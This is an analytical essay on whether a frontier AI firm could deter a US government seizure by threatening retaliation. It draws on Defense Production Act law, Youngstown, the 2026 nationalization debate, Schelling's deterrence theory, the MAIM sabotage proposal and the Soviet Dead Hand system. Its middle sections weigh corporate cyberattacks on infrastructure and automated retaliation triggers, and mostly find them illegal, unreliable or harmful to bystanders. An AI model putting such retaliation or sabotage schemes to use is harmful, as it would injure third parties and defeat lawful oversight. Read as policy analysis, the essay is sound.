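# Could an AI firm deter a state from seizing it by threatening retaliation?

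## What seizure would mean and what the firm could threaten

A frontier AI firm builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The main American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments want more say in who uses these models and for what, and in 2026 the possibility of the US government taking over one of these firms became a normal subject of political debate.

Seizure here means a state taking control of a firm's property, management or models against the firm's will, with or without compensation. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect more harm than gain from it. States have long tried to deter one another, but it would be more unusual for a company to deter the state whose laws it operates under. The company would have to threaten enough harm to matter. One objection is that the threat would make the company an enemy of the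 state. Another is that the state has the force to settle the matter anyway, a line of argument associated with the technology analyst Ben Thompson. No AI firm is known to have threatened retaliation against a government.

### What there is to seize

The central asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weight files and enough computers can run the model. But frontier models run in data centers full of specialized chips, and the firms rent much of that hardware. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's reconstruction of Anthropic's finances ahead of its share offering, lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business and a reported $1.25 billion a month to xAI, a competitor. If the capacity does not arrive, Anthropic has nothing to sell, a risk that Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*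 describes to prospective investors.

A state that seized the weights could run the current model, but training the next one would also require staff who know how the firm made the last, and they could resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds energy deals and business customers to these complications, and treats them all as a reason Washington would rather steer the labs than own them. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and intellectual property that nobody could settle quickly.

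This entanglement also helps the state, because cloud providers are separate companies with their own dealings with government. When officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud arm had raised the alarm, according to The Cairo Review. A state that wants to control a firm's models might gain much of that control by pressuring the firm's cloud provider.

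### How an American government could take control

The mildest form of control leaves the owners in place but takes away their freedom to refuse a customer. Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I. The first, which agencies use routinely, lets the government buy the same product as everyone else but get it sooner. The second lets the president force a company to take on a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Presidents used this second power to ration aluminum and copper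 in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but its outer limits are largely untested.

The second power's reach over an AI firm is uncertain. If the government wanted a model without the restrictions that the firm writes into its contracts, officials would call this the same product on different terms, while the firm would call it a product that it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks neither side has a sure case, but that the broad allocation language favors the government. Forcing the firm to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations by default let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining might also be compelled speech under the First Amendment, a question no court has settled.

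A firm that defies a Defense Production Act order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a resisting firm to comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order. Firms ordinarily respond to coercion by an American government this way, so a firm would have reason to retaliate only if it thought retaliation would work better than suing.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap bill, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that it had become law. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal that would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration has read "national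 defense" broadly. In October it put $42 million of DPA money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes. That was a subsidy under a different title from the one that compels supply, but it gives some idea of how much the phrase can cover.

A taking goes further, because it transfers ownership. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including corporate stock, for public use if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all the shares for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still hire and fire the board. By the same arithmetic, 51% of Anthropic at its target valuation of $1.4 trillion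 would cost about $714 billion.

But the government may not need to take 51% of the company's value to control it. Anthropic's planned share structure puts control in two special shares, neither of which has any claim on the company's economic value. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the directors, and the other carries 50.1% of the votes. If the government took these shares, Porcaro guesses that just compensation would be above zero but perhaps far below $1.4 trillion. This is speculation about a maneuver that no court has ruled on, and Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and judges to be wary. Still, the share structure shows that control of an AI firm can change hands without anyone seizing its data centers.

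The government can also acquire shares by bargaining with firms that are poorly placed to refuse. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government has often asked for equity in return for federal money that originally didn't require it. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of roughly 20 such holdings by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A small stake gives the state influence and a share of the profits, but does not by itself let it give the firm orders.

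The most literal form of seizure is occupation, in which officials take possession of the premises and run the business. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike was about to shut down the steel industry. He ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued.

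The steel companies won. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supported Truman's order. Being commander in chief did not entitle the president to take private property to keep a labor dispute from halting production. Title II of the DPA did include a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. That title lapsed on June 30, 1953, as Nicastro (2024) told a House committee, and the DPA's current titles contain no replacement.

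*Youngstown* limits presidents who act alone. It does not protect a firm from a president and a Congress who agree, and in that case the firm's owners could dispute only the compensation. Its protection may also come too late. The Court took just under eight weeks to rule, and the owners then got their mills back. Unlike a steel mill, an AI model can be copied, and officials who held the firm's computers could copy the weights well within eight weeks. An order to vacate the building would not by itself retrieve the copy.

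### The argument over nationalization in 2026

Some of the loudest warnings about nationalization have come from inside the industry. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, telling a technology summit in March 2026 that firms which take white-collar jobs and snub the military are inviting nationalization. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed possible that building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most work) would be better as a government project, though he added that this did not look very likely on the current course. By June, Karp was saying that those who want to nationalize had the momentum.

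The calls come from both the left and the right. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares to a public fund that would get votes, board seats and dividends. On the right, Lichtenberg recounts, Steve Bannon's *War Room* program had spent months attacking AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. On June 5, President Donald Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI firms and make the public partners in "this revolution".

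Supporters of public stakes have a reasonable case. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) argues that decades of publicly funded research went into these models and public policy shelters the firms that sell them, so the public should share in the gains and have some leverage over how firms deploy the most powerful systems. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) argues that the owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and that the government should use the DPA to take it without paying them. This is at least consistent as a claim about sovereignty, since few people think a private party should own such a weapon. But the plan is legally flawed, because the DPA compels supply and no longer provides for requisition, and the Fifth Amendment requires payment.

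Opponents of nationalization fear a merger of state and company more than they fear the company. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization could leave America with a social credit system like China's even if it won the technology race. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that if the government held a stake, officials would choose the firms and technical approaches instead. He objects to both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes, and holds that broad taxes or general regulation could address the concerns behind such proposals. The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would profit from companies it regulates.

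Thierer's argument seems strongest against proposals to share the wealth, because a tax could do that with less disruption. It is weaker where the worry is that one model is dangerous in private hands, and here the firms' own actions have given the other side an argument. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyber operations. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that does this has conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch.

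Much of what people called nationalization in 2026 was not seizure in the sense used here. OpenAI, for example, proposed giving the government 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that Altman wanted the other leading firms to do the same. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes this as a payoff to a president who would otherwise attack the companies. That may be part of the explanation, but Altman had been pitching a government stake since early 2025. Trump's remarks about the idea surprised some other firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

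Outright seizure looks unlikely in the near term, as Porcaro says. The Cairo Review expects the state to tighten control gradually, first with reporting duties, then with conditions on release, then with classified joint work, and to take over only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. It names four things that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

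### Why a state would seize

A state might want to possess the firm's AI capability. If its armed forces come to rely on a model for cyber operations or planning, the state will want access that no supplier can cut off. That requires the weights and computers in working order, and probably much of the staff.

A government might instead want to stop the firm from having the capability. Porcaro imagines a company most of the way to developing a technology that is especially dangerous or hard to control, or one whose laboratory has produced a bioweapon. In such cases, the government could shut the firm down without needing to run it.

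The state might instead want to redirect the capability, keeping the firm at work under different instructions. Sanders's board seats would serve this aim, and so would the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 that Anthropic drop its contractual bans on use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Redirection needs willing engineers more than the other aims do.

Real governments will have mixed motives, but the differences affect which threats would deter them. A threat to delete the weights should worry a state that hopes to use them, but carrying it out would help a state that wants the model gone.

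### What the firm could threaten

Retaliation means harm that the firm would do in response to seizure, not harm that seizure causes by itself. Porcaro thinks engineers might leave and the market might fall after a takeover. That harm may well make the state hesitate, but it isn't retaliation, because nobody has carried out a threat.

The firm could threaten cyberattacks to disrupt computers belonging to the government, businesses or the public. Models such as Mythos make this conceivable for a company. Anthropic says Mythos outperforms humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency has used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Such an attack would harm third parties and be a serious crime.

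The firm could also threaten to destroy its own assets by deleting the weights or wrecking the hardware it owns. This would first hurt the firm and its shareholders. It would hurt the state only by denying it something it hoped to have, and only if no other copy existed.

The last possibility is withholding, which means refusing to supply or continue a service, without damaging anything that belongs to others. The nearest case on record is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but that was a supplier's position in a contract dispute, and Anthropic did not present it as punishment for a seizure. The law generally lets companies decline business. If the government issued a valid order under Title I of the DPA, however, a firm that kept refusing would be breaking the law, even though it had damaged nothing.

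## When a threat would make the state hold back

A threat of retaliation deters a government from seizing an AI firm if it makes seizure look worse than leaving the firm alone. Even if the threatened harm is large, officials must believe that it would follow a seizure and would not happen otherwise.

Much of the theory of deterrence dates from the Cold War. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), describes deterrence as the use of potential force. Deterrence only makes sense if the two sides have some shared interests as well as a conflict. A state and an AI firm may disagree about who should control the models, but they share an interest in keeping the electricity on.

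### What counts as a threat

Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A shop that says it will match a rival's price cut is only giving a warning, since matching the cut would be in its interest anyway. A threat is a commitment to do something the threatener would rather not do, either before or after the event. An AI firm's threat to retaliate would be of this kind, because once the state had taken the firm, attacking government computers would not undo the seizure and could send the people responsible to prison. Officials would know this and might expect the firm to back down.

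A threat can work even if carrying it out would ruin the threatener, so long as the target believes it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A bomb-maker walks around London with explosives in his coat and a hand on the trigger. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. An AI firm with a strong cyber model may be able to retaliate, but nothing in its record suggests that it would do so, and whether it would is a hard question.

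The bomb-maker relies on punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker. In 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished this from denial, which means making the attack unlikely to succeed. An AI firm has little hope of stopping a seizure by force, because it can't keep the police out of its offices. It could only try to make what the state seized worthless. Schelling points out, though, that resistance with no hope of winning can still deter if it would do the attacker enough harm. The Swiss of the fifteenth century kept enemies away partly by the harm they did in battles they lost.

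### The calculation

Let V be the value to the state of possessing the firm, C the cost of seizure without any threat, and H the harm that the firm threatens. Let p be the chance that the firm attempts this harm and succeeds. Finally, let Y be the cost of restraint, which is what the state loses by leaving the firm independent. A state that seizes can expect V − C − pH, and a state that holds back gets −Y. So the state seizes if

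V − C − pH > −Y

and the threat deters only if p is greater than (V + Y − C) / H.

Suppose V is 100, C is 20, H is 300 and Y is 30. Without a threat, seizing is worth 80 to the state and holding back is worth −30, so seizing is better by 110. The threat deters the state only if the expected harm, 300p, exceeds 110, which requires p to be above about 0.37. A threat of harm three times as large as the prize therefore fails if officials put p at one in three.

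These numbers are illustrative and their units are arbitrary. Nobody has measured any of them. If V includes reliable military access to the firm's models, including the lack of that access in Y would count the same thing twice. Y should cover only other losses, such as the risk that an independent firm lets a foreign government steal its models.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

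| Change | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| V rises to 200 | 0.70 |
| V falls to 50 | 0.20 |
| C rises to 80 | 0.17 |
| C falls to 5 | 0.42 |
| H rises to 600 | 0.18 |
| H falls to 150 | 0.73 |
| Y rises to 130 | 0.70 |
| Y falls to 0 | 0.27 |

Some threats can't work, however credible they are. If H is below 110, even certain retaliation would harm the state less than seizing the firm would benefit it. The same is true if Y is above 220, as it might be for a government that believes an independent firm is about to cause a catastrophe. If C is above 130, the state holds back without any threat.

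Doubling H halves the value of p that the firm needs, but a larger threat can also be harder to believe. Schelling argues that this is the only way a threat can be too large, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. The limit is serious for an AI firm. Few officials would believe that a company would black out a city over a seat on its board, so raising H would probably lower p.

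The probability p is the chance that the firm tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If officials think an attack would succeed half the time, they will hold back only if they put the chance of an attempt above 73%. If they think it would succeed less than 37% of the time, the firm can't deter them even by convincing them that it is certain to try. Deterrence depends on the officials' estimate, which may be wrong. A government that overrates its defenses might seize the firm and suffer the harm, which would leave both sides worse off than if the firm had never made the threat.

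The state is also made up of many people, and Schelling warns that a government does not reach a decision the way a person does. A general who wants the models might put V at 200, while the official responsible for hospital networks thinks mostly about H. The same threat could persuade one and not the other, and the outcome would then depend on which one the president listened to.

Schelling derived the same threshold differently. He sets the target's payoff at 0 if it holds back, 1 if it goes ahead unpunished and −X if it goes ahead and is punished. The threat works if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). In the example, unpunished seizure is 110 better for the state than restraint, and punished seizure is 190 worse. On Schelling's scale, X is 190/110, or about 1.73, so the threshold is again 0.37.

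He also asks when a threat is worth making, given that it might fail for reasons the threatener can't control, such as officials not taking it seriously or the order to seize having already gone out. Suppose F is the chance of such a failure, and L is the firm's loss if it retaliates, as a multiple of the value it places on its independence. If we assume for simplicity that any attack succeeds, then by Schelling's reasoning the threat is worth making only if p is less than (1 − F)/(F × L). If F is one half and p is at its minimum of 0.37, L has to be below about 2.7. Managers who expected prison and the end of the company might well put L higher. In that case, no threat would be both strong enough to deter the state and safe enough for the firm to make.

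Denial reduces V instead of adding to H. If the firm could ensure that the state got nothing of value, seizing would be worth −20, which is still better than the −30 from holding back. The state would take over a ruined firm to be rid of an independent one. This result depends on Y being larger than C and on seizure removing all of Y, but it shows that denial may not be enough to deter the state.

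### What seizure would destroy by itself

A state might hold back because of the cost C alone. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, gives the fullest account of this cost. It follows an imaginary dispute between the government and Anthropic from start to finish.

In this scenario, the government first forces the firm to hand over an existing model on the government's terms, but within three months better ones are on sale. It then asks for the newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests because of how the firm trained it. So the government forces the firm to retrain the model. In response, employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the retraining takes twice as long as normal. Over a month, three or four key people resign, probably starting with safety researchers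 who are rich enough to give up their shares.

The next problem is money, because the firm has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that it could always raise more. Now investors worry that the government will take what they paid for, so new funding is harder to get. The government can't let the firm collapse, so it guarantees the firm's debts and in return takes board seats and adds classified work. Security clearances divide the staff. Customers gradually leave for faster competitors, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

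A state might hold back because, as Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. Officials can copy the weights, but they can't force a researcher to have a good idea. According to jhallard, this matters a great deal at the frontier because much of the knowledge that keeps a lab ahead is in the heads of a few people who have never written it down.

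The essay is a thought experiment, and its author expects many of the details to turn out wrong. The claim that a public fight with the government would frighten investors already looks doubtful. Anthropic had such a fight in early 2026 and was still aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion later that year. This isn't a full test, because the government did not go as far as forced retraining.

C may also shrink. The labs are trying to automate their own research, which jhallard thinks will weaken their position. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research is more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of practice managing. jhallard also suggests that, over a long enough period, the government may get control just by waiting. As automation improved, the models would also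 become more useful to a state that had lost the staff, so V would rise as C fell. With V at 150 and C at 5, the firm needs p to exceed 0.58, so a threat that is strong enough today could fail in a few years.

These losses would follow a seizure with or without a threat, so the threat adds only pH. If a government left a firm alone after a threat, that would not show that the threat had worked, since C alone might have deterred it.

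The two costs add up, however. If C were 100, the state would gain only 30 by seizing, and a threat with a 10% chance of being carried out successfully would be enough to deter it. But the firm might do as well by convincing officials that C was higher than they thought, which would involve no crime.

### Why the threat has to come before the seizure

A firm might hope to use its threat after a takeover, to make the state give it back. Schelling calls this compellence, and he thinks it is usually harder than deterrence. In his example, if I want to deter you from driving forward, I can park across your path and wait, and you have to decide whether to hit me. If you want to compel me to move, you have to drive at me too fast to stop.

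Before a seizure, the firm can make its threat and then wait, with no deadline, for as long as the state holds back. After a seizure, it would have to start doing harm and keep going until the state gave in. It would also need to set a deadline and say what counts as giving in. That is hard to define when the firm's main asset is its model weights, because officials could return the offices and keep a copy.

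Giving in would also be humiliating, because a government that hands back an AI firm during a cyberattack has plainly surrendered, whereas one that never seized the firm can say that it never wanted to. Schelling gives the example of Quemoy, a small island that Chinese forces were threatening in the 1950s. He recalls that the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles saw no vital American interest in the island but thought that leaving it under duress would do the United States too much harm.

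In the example, once the state has taken over the firm, it has already incurred C and can't undo that by handing the firm back. If it does hand the firm back, it gives up V, bears Y again and suffers some humiliation, S. The threat now works only if p exceeds (V + Y + S)/H. That threshold is 0.43 if S is zero and 0.60 if S is 50, compared with 0.37 before the seizure. Meanwhile, p has probably fallen, because the firm has lost its computers and perhaps its managers.

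A state that understood this would seize the firm before it could make a threat. Schelling says that carrying out the act first is the best defense against a threat. After a surprise takeover, the firm could only try to make the state give back control, which is harder than deterring a seizure.

The state could also move slowly. Schelling observes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water works as well and is less likely to start a fight. A government could put pressure on the firm's cloud provider, then issue an order under the Defense Production Act, then ask for a board seat. The firm would find it hard to decide which of these steps should set off retaliation. Hardly anyone will believe a threat to retaliate against any order, but if the firm threatens to retaliate only when officials occupy its offices, the state can get most of what it wants without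 occupying them.

Schelling's remedy is to divide the threat as well, with a small punishment for each small step. The first few punishments then show that the rest will follow. This works for a donor that trims its aid each time the recipient misuses some of it. It would work badly for a firm whose punishments were illegal, because even a minor cyberattack would give the state a good reason to take over the whole company.

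### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to believe. Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certain one. If I say I'll tip over our rowing boat and drown us both unless you row, you won't believe me. If I start rocking the boat, you may take me more seriously, because it could tip over even if I don't want it to.

A threat would deter the state only if the firm didn't fully control whether retaliation followed. A firm that said it might choose to retaliate would gain little, because officials could guess that it would back down once the seizure had happened and prison was a real prospect. The threat would be more believable if a seizure were likely to cause a few chaotic days that nobody fully controlled, in which an angry engineer might act alone. Officials who doubted that the board would ever order an attack might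 still accept that one could happen without its order.

The state's leaders would probably not think such a disaster very likely, though. A 10% chance of a harm of 300 adds only 30 to the expected cost, and the threat has to add 110. The disaster would have to be nearly four times as large, or C would have to provide most of the deterrence. Chaos that would happen anyway belongs in C, and it becomes part of a threat only if the firm deliberately makes it more likely.

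Giving up control also creates a risk of retaliating by mistake. Schelling points out that a dog trained to bite trespassers may also bite people who aren't trespassing. If a firm arranged to retaliate without a final human decision, an ordinary power cut or a routine court order might trigger the retaliation. The state would then be in some danger even if it left the firm alone.

### What restraint would buy

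A threat is supposed to offer a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only because it implies that I won't shoot if you stop. Schelling calls this implied promise an assurance. If officials expected the firm to harm them whether or not they seized it, the threat would give them no reason to hold back.

Let q be the chance that the same harm comes even if the state leaves the firm alone. The state now gets −Y − qH by holding back, so p − q has to exceed 0.37. If q is 0.2, p has to be above 0.57. The assurance does not need to be perfect, but the more the state doubts it, the higher p has to be for the threat to work.

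Officials would have good reasons to doubt that the firm would attack only if seized. A firm that could cripple infrastructure in response to a seizure could also do so over a tax bill or a criminal investigation. Even if its present managers were sincere, their successors might not be, and a thief or a disloyal employee might gain the same capability. The danger would last as long as the firm stayed independent. A 5% chance of such an attack each year means a 23% chance of at least one over five years and 40% over ten. If seizure would end the danger, then over ten years the firm would need p to be above 0.77 to deter the state.

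This is a general problem with coercion. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, and concludes that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly argues that their targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply, illustrating this with efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

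Those were attempts to make governments give something up. A firm that only wants the state to do nothing may have an easier task. Schelling thinks assurances are easier in deterrence, because each day that passes without incident confirms them. A firm that had held a dangerous capability for ten years without using it could cite that record as some evidence of restraint.

But making the threat would itself limit the reassurance the firm could give. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the assurance in a threat, a promise not to harm someone who complies, from the broader message that one means no harm. AI firms normally give regulators and customers the broader message. After threatening the government, a firm could offer only the conditional promise.

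The firm also could not easily use the law to back up that promise. Schelling observes that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, because others can rely on a contract that a court will enforce. This power would help an AI firm assure the military that it will keep supplying a model, but not that it will refrain from cyberattacks, which are already crimes. The firm would have announced that it was willing to break the law, so another legal penalty would not reassure the state.

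A weak assurance can even make the state seize the firm sooner. Schelling notes that if one side believes an attack is coming anyway, it has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly. The threat itself may also increase Y by making the firm look like an enemy.

### How this differs from sabotage between states

The closest proposal to this idea in AI policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which concerns rival governments and is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. If every state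 expected such sabotage, none would try to race ahead.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Data centers above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders could still do damage. An attacker could escalate from spying to secret interference with training, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider conflict. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side to know in advance how the other would respond, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

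Part of this reasoning does apply to a firm. A cheap attack can put a very expensive project at risk, no matter who the attacker is. MAIM also relies heavily on denial, since the racing state loses what it was racing for. A firm that threatened to destroy its own models would be trying something similar.

But the proposal assumes that no authority stands above the states and that each has to look after its own security. An AI firm is under the authority of the state it would be threatening. If China sabotaged an American data center, the United States could retaliate, but it could not send the police to arrest China's leaders. It could arrest an AI firm's managers in an afternoon, possibly before they had done anything. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. A firm can't count on being able to do so when its staff, bank accounts and computers are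 all within the state's reach.

Disclosing its plans would also hurt the firm. A government can announce how it would respond to a rival's project, and doing so makes the standoff safer. A company that published a list of planned cyberattacks would give prosecutors evidence, but a secret list would deter nobody. The firm would also need to prove that the attacks would work, and Schelling notes that showing an enemy a weapon may help the enemy prepare a defense. A government that learned which weaknesses the firm had found could fix them.

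Two states could inspect each other's data centers, but inspection between a state and a firm would be one-sided. The firm could let officials in, yet it would have no way to check whether they were planning to seize it. It might also get very little notice. A race to superintelligence takes years and needs enormous buildings that satellites can see, while a government could prepare the order to seize a company before anyone outside the government knew about it.

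Under MAIM, states would sabotage the project that caused the alarm, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centers in remote places so that an attack would not endanger cities. This ties the harm closely to the act it is meant to prevent. Schelling thinks such a tie is useful because it shows where the threatener's demands end. If a firm attacked power or banking in response to a seizure, the harm would have no such tie to the seizure, and most of the people hurt would have had no say in it.

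## Whether the firm would carry the threat out

Suppose officials have taken over the firm. Its managers had threatened to disrupt government computers if this happened, and must now decide whether to do it. The attack can no longer prevent the seizure. Executives could go to prison for it, and any employees who helped could face arrest or violence. The shareholders might lose their compensation to claims for damages. The managers have nothing to gain unless the attack could force the state to give the firm back, which is harder than deterring the seizure.

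Game theorists analyze such cases by working out the last decision first, a method called backward induction. The tree below keeps the state's numbers from the earlier example, in which the state gains 80 from an unpunished seizure, loses 30 if it holds back and would lose 300 if the firm retaliated. The firm's numbers are also illustrative. The firm loses 100 if its independence ends, and its people lose another 200 if it retaliates.

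```
State
├── holds back ................. state  −30, firm    0
└── seizes ── Firm
              ├── submits ...... state   80, firm −100
              └── retaliates ... state −220, firm −300
```

Once the state has seized the firm, the firm gets −100 if it submits and −300 if it retaliates, so it submits. Officials who can work this out expect the state to get 80 from seizing the firm and −30 from leaving it alone, so they seize it. The −220 the state would get if the firm retaliated doesn't affect their decision, because they don't expect retaliation. Threatening twice the harm would lower that payoff to −520 but wouldn't change their decision.

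This assumes that officials know what the firm wants and that the firm acts on a calculation. Officials may be unsure of both, but they would still hold back if they put the chance of retaliation above 0.37, the threshold in the earlier example. So the firm has to give them some reason to think retaliation is likely enough to deter them, even though retaliating would be against its own interests.

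### Reputation

People sometimes carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them, so that others will believe the next one. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the example of a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. In a particular case, retaliating may cost the firm more than it brings in, even allowing for the effect on its reputation. But Gauthier thinks it is rational to stick to the policy if the firm is still better off than it would have been without one.

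A firm in a price war expects to stay in business, so it can benefit later from a reputation for retaliating. An AI firm that the state has taken over can't, because it is no longer an independent company. Other AI firms might benefit, since a government that had suffered one attack might hesitate before seizing a second lab. But the executives would be going to prison to protect their competitors. If they hoped to start another company one day, a reputation for attacking public services would be unlikely to attract investors.

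Reputation does more to make a threat credible in disputes that the firm will survive. A firm that challenges every government order in court, even when the case isn't worth the legal fees, may lead officials to expect a lawsuit each time. But that record is no evidence that the firm would attack a power company, and years of taking its disputes to court may suggest that it wouldn't.

### Taking the choice away

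If the threat fails because the managers would choose to submit, they could try to make submitting impossible. The state's payoff would then be −220 if it seized the firm and −30 if it held back, so it would hold back.

The strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer that would respond to a nuclear attack by setting off enough bombs to destroy human life. Such a machine would be frightening, and an enemy could not hope that its owner would decide not to retaliate. But Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it if something went wrong.

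The Soviet Union built at least part of something similar, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on by sending part of the launch codes to a radio bunker. A small team there had to carry out some mechanical steps, and the rest was automatic. If the equipment lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would launch rockets that flew over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. The missiles could then take off without their local crews' help. Blair describes an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which one of these rockets relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off.

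Viktor Surikov, one of the system's designers, gave a different account in *Interview with Viktor M. Surikov* (Hines, 1993). He said that he and his staff had designed a trigger with sensors for tremors, light and radiation. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized". *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes interviews in which some people doubted that the system was reliable or ever fully deployed, but which also raised the possibility that it needed no human approval. Nobody has settled the matter in public. If Surikov was right, a military command that feared complete destruction still refused to automate the final decision.

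An AI firm would find automatic retaliation even harder to get right. A nuclear attack causes flashes, tremors and radiation that hardly anything else produces, but a government can seize a company through paperwork alone. If the government acquired Anthropic's two special shares, no sensor would register it, and a cloud outage might look like an occupation.

Mistakes would hurt the firm as well as the public. Suppose the firm faces a 5% chance of seizure each year, and an automatic response would deter it completely. On the numbers in the tree, the device is worth 5 a year to the firm. A false alarm would reduce its payoff by 300, since its people would go to prison for an unprovoked attack. So the device is worth having only if it goes off by mistake less than once in 60 years. The Soviet military could test its system by firing missiles at an empty range, but the firm would have no lawful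 way to rehearse an attack on real infrastructure. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. The same would probably be true for the firm, because frozen accounts and urgent government orders are hard to distinguish from the start of a takeover.

The general staff dealt with this partly by leaving the system off until it was needed. A firm could do the same, but then the device would be off during a surprise seizure.

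The firm would also have to tell the government that the device existed. Blair calls the Soviet system secret, and a secret system could retaliate but could not deter anyone who didn't know about it. If the firm revealed a device that was sure to work, officials might tolerate a lot of danger before they risked setting it off. In the example, they would hold back unless they put the chance of an accidental attack above 63%.

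But they could also try to disable the device first. A government can search a domestic company's offices, question the people who built the device and ask the cloud provider for help, whereas the United States could not send technicians into a Soviet bunker. If officials thought they had a two in three chance of disabling the device, the chance of retaliation would fall to one in three, which is too low to deter them.

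### Intending to do what one would not want to do

The managers might hope that sincerely resolving to retaliate would be enough, without a machine. Bluffing would be simpler. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) thinks bluffing is generally promising, but he lists cases in which the other side is likely to see through it. One is when a group makes decisions collectively, as a company does. Its board discusses important plans, its lawyers review them, and anyone involved might talk.

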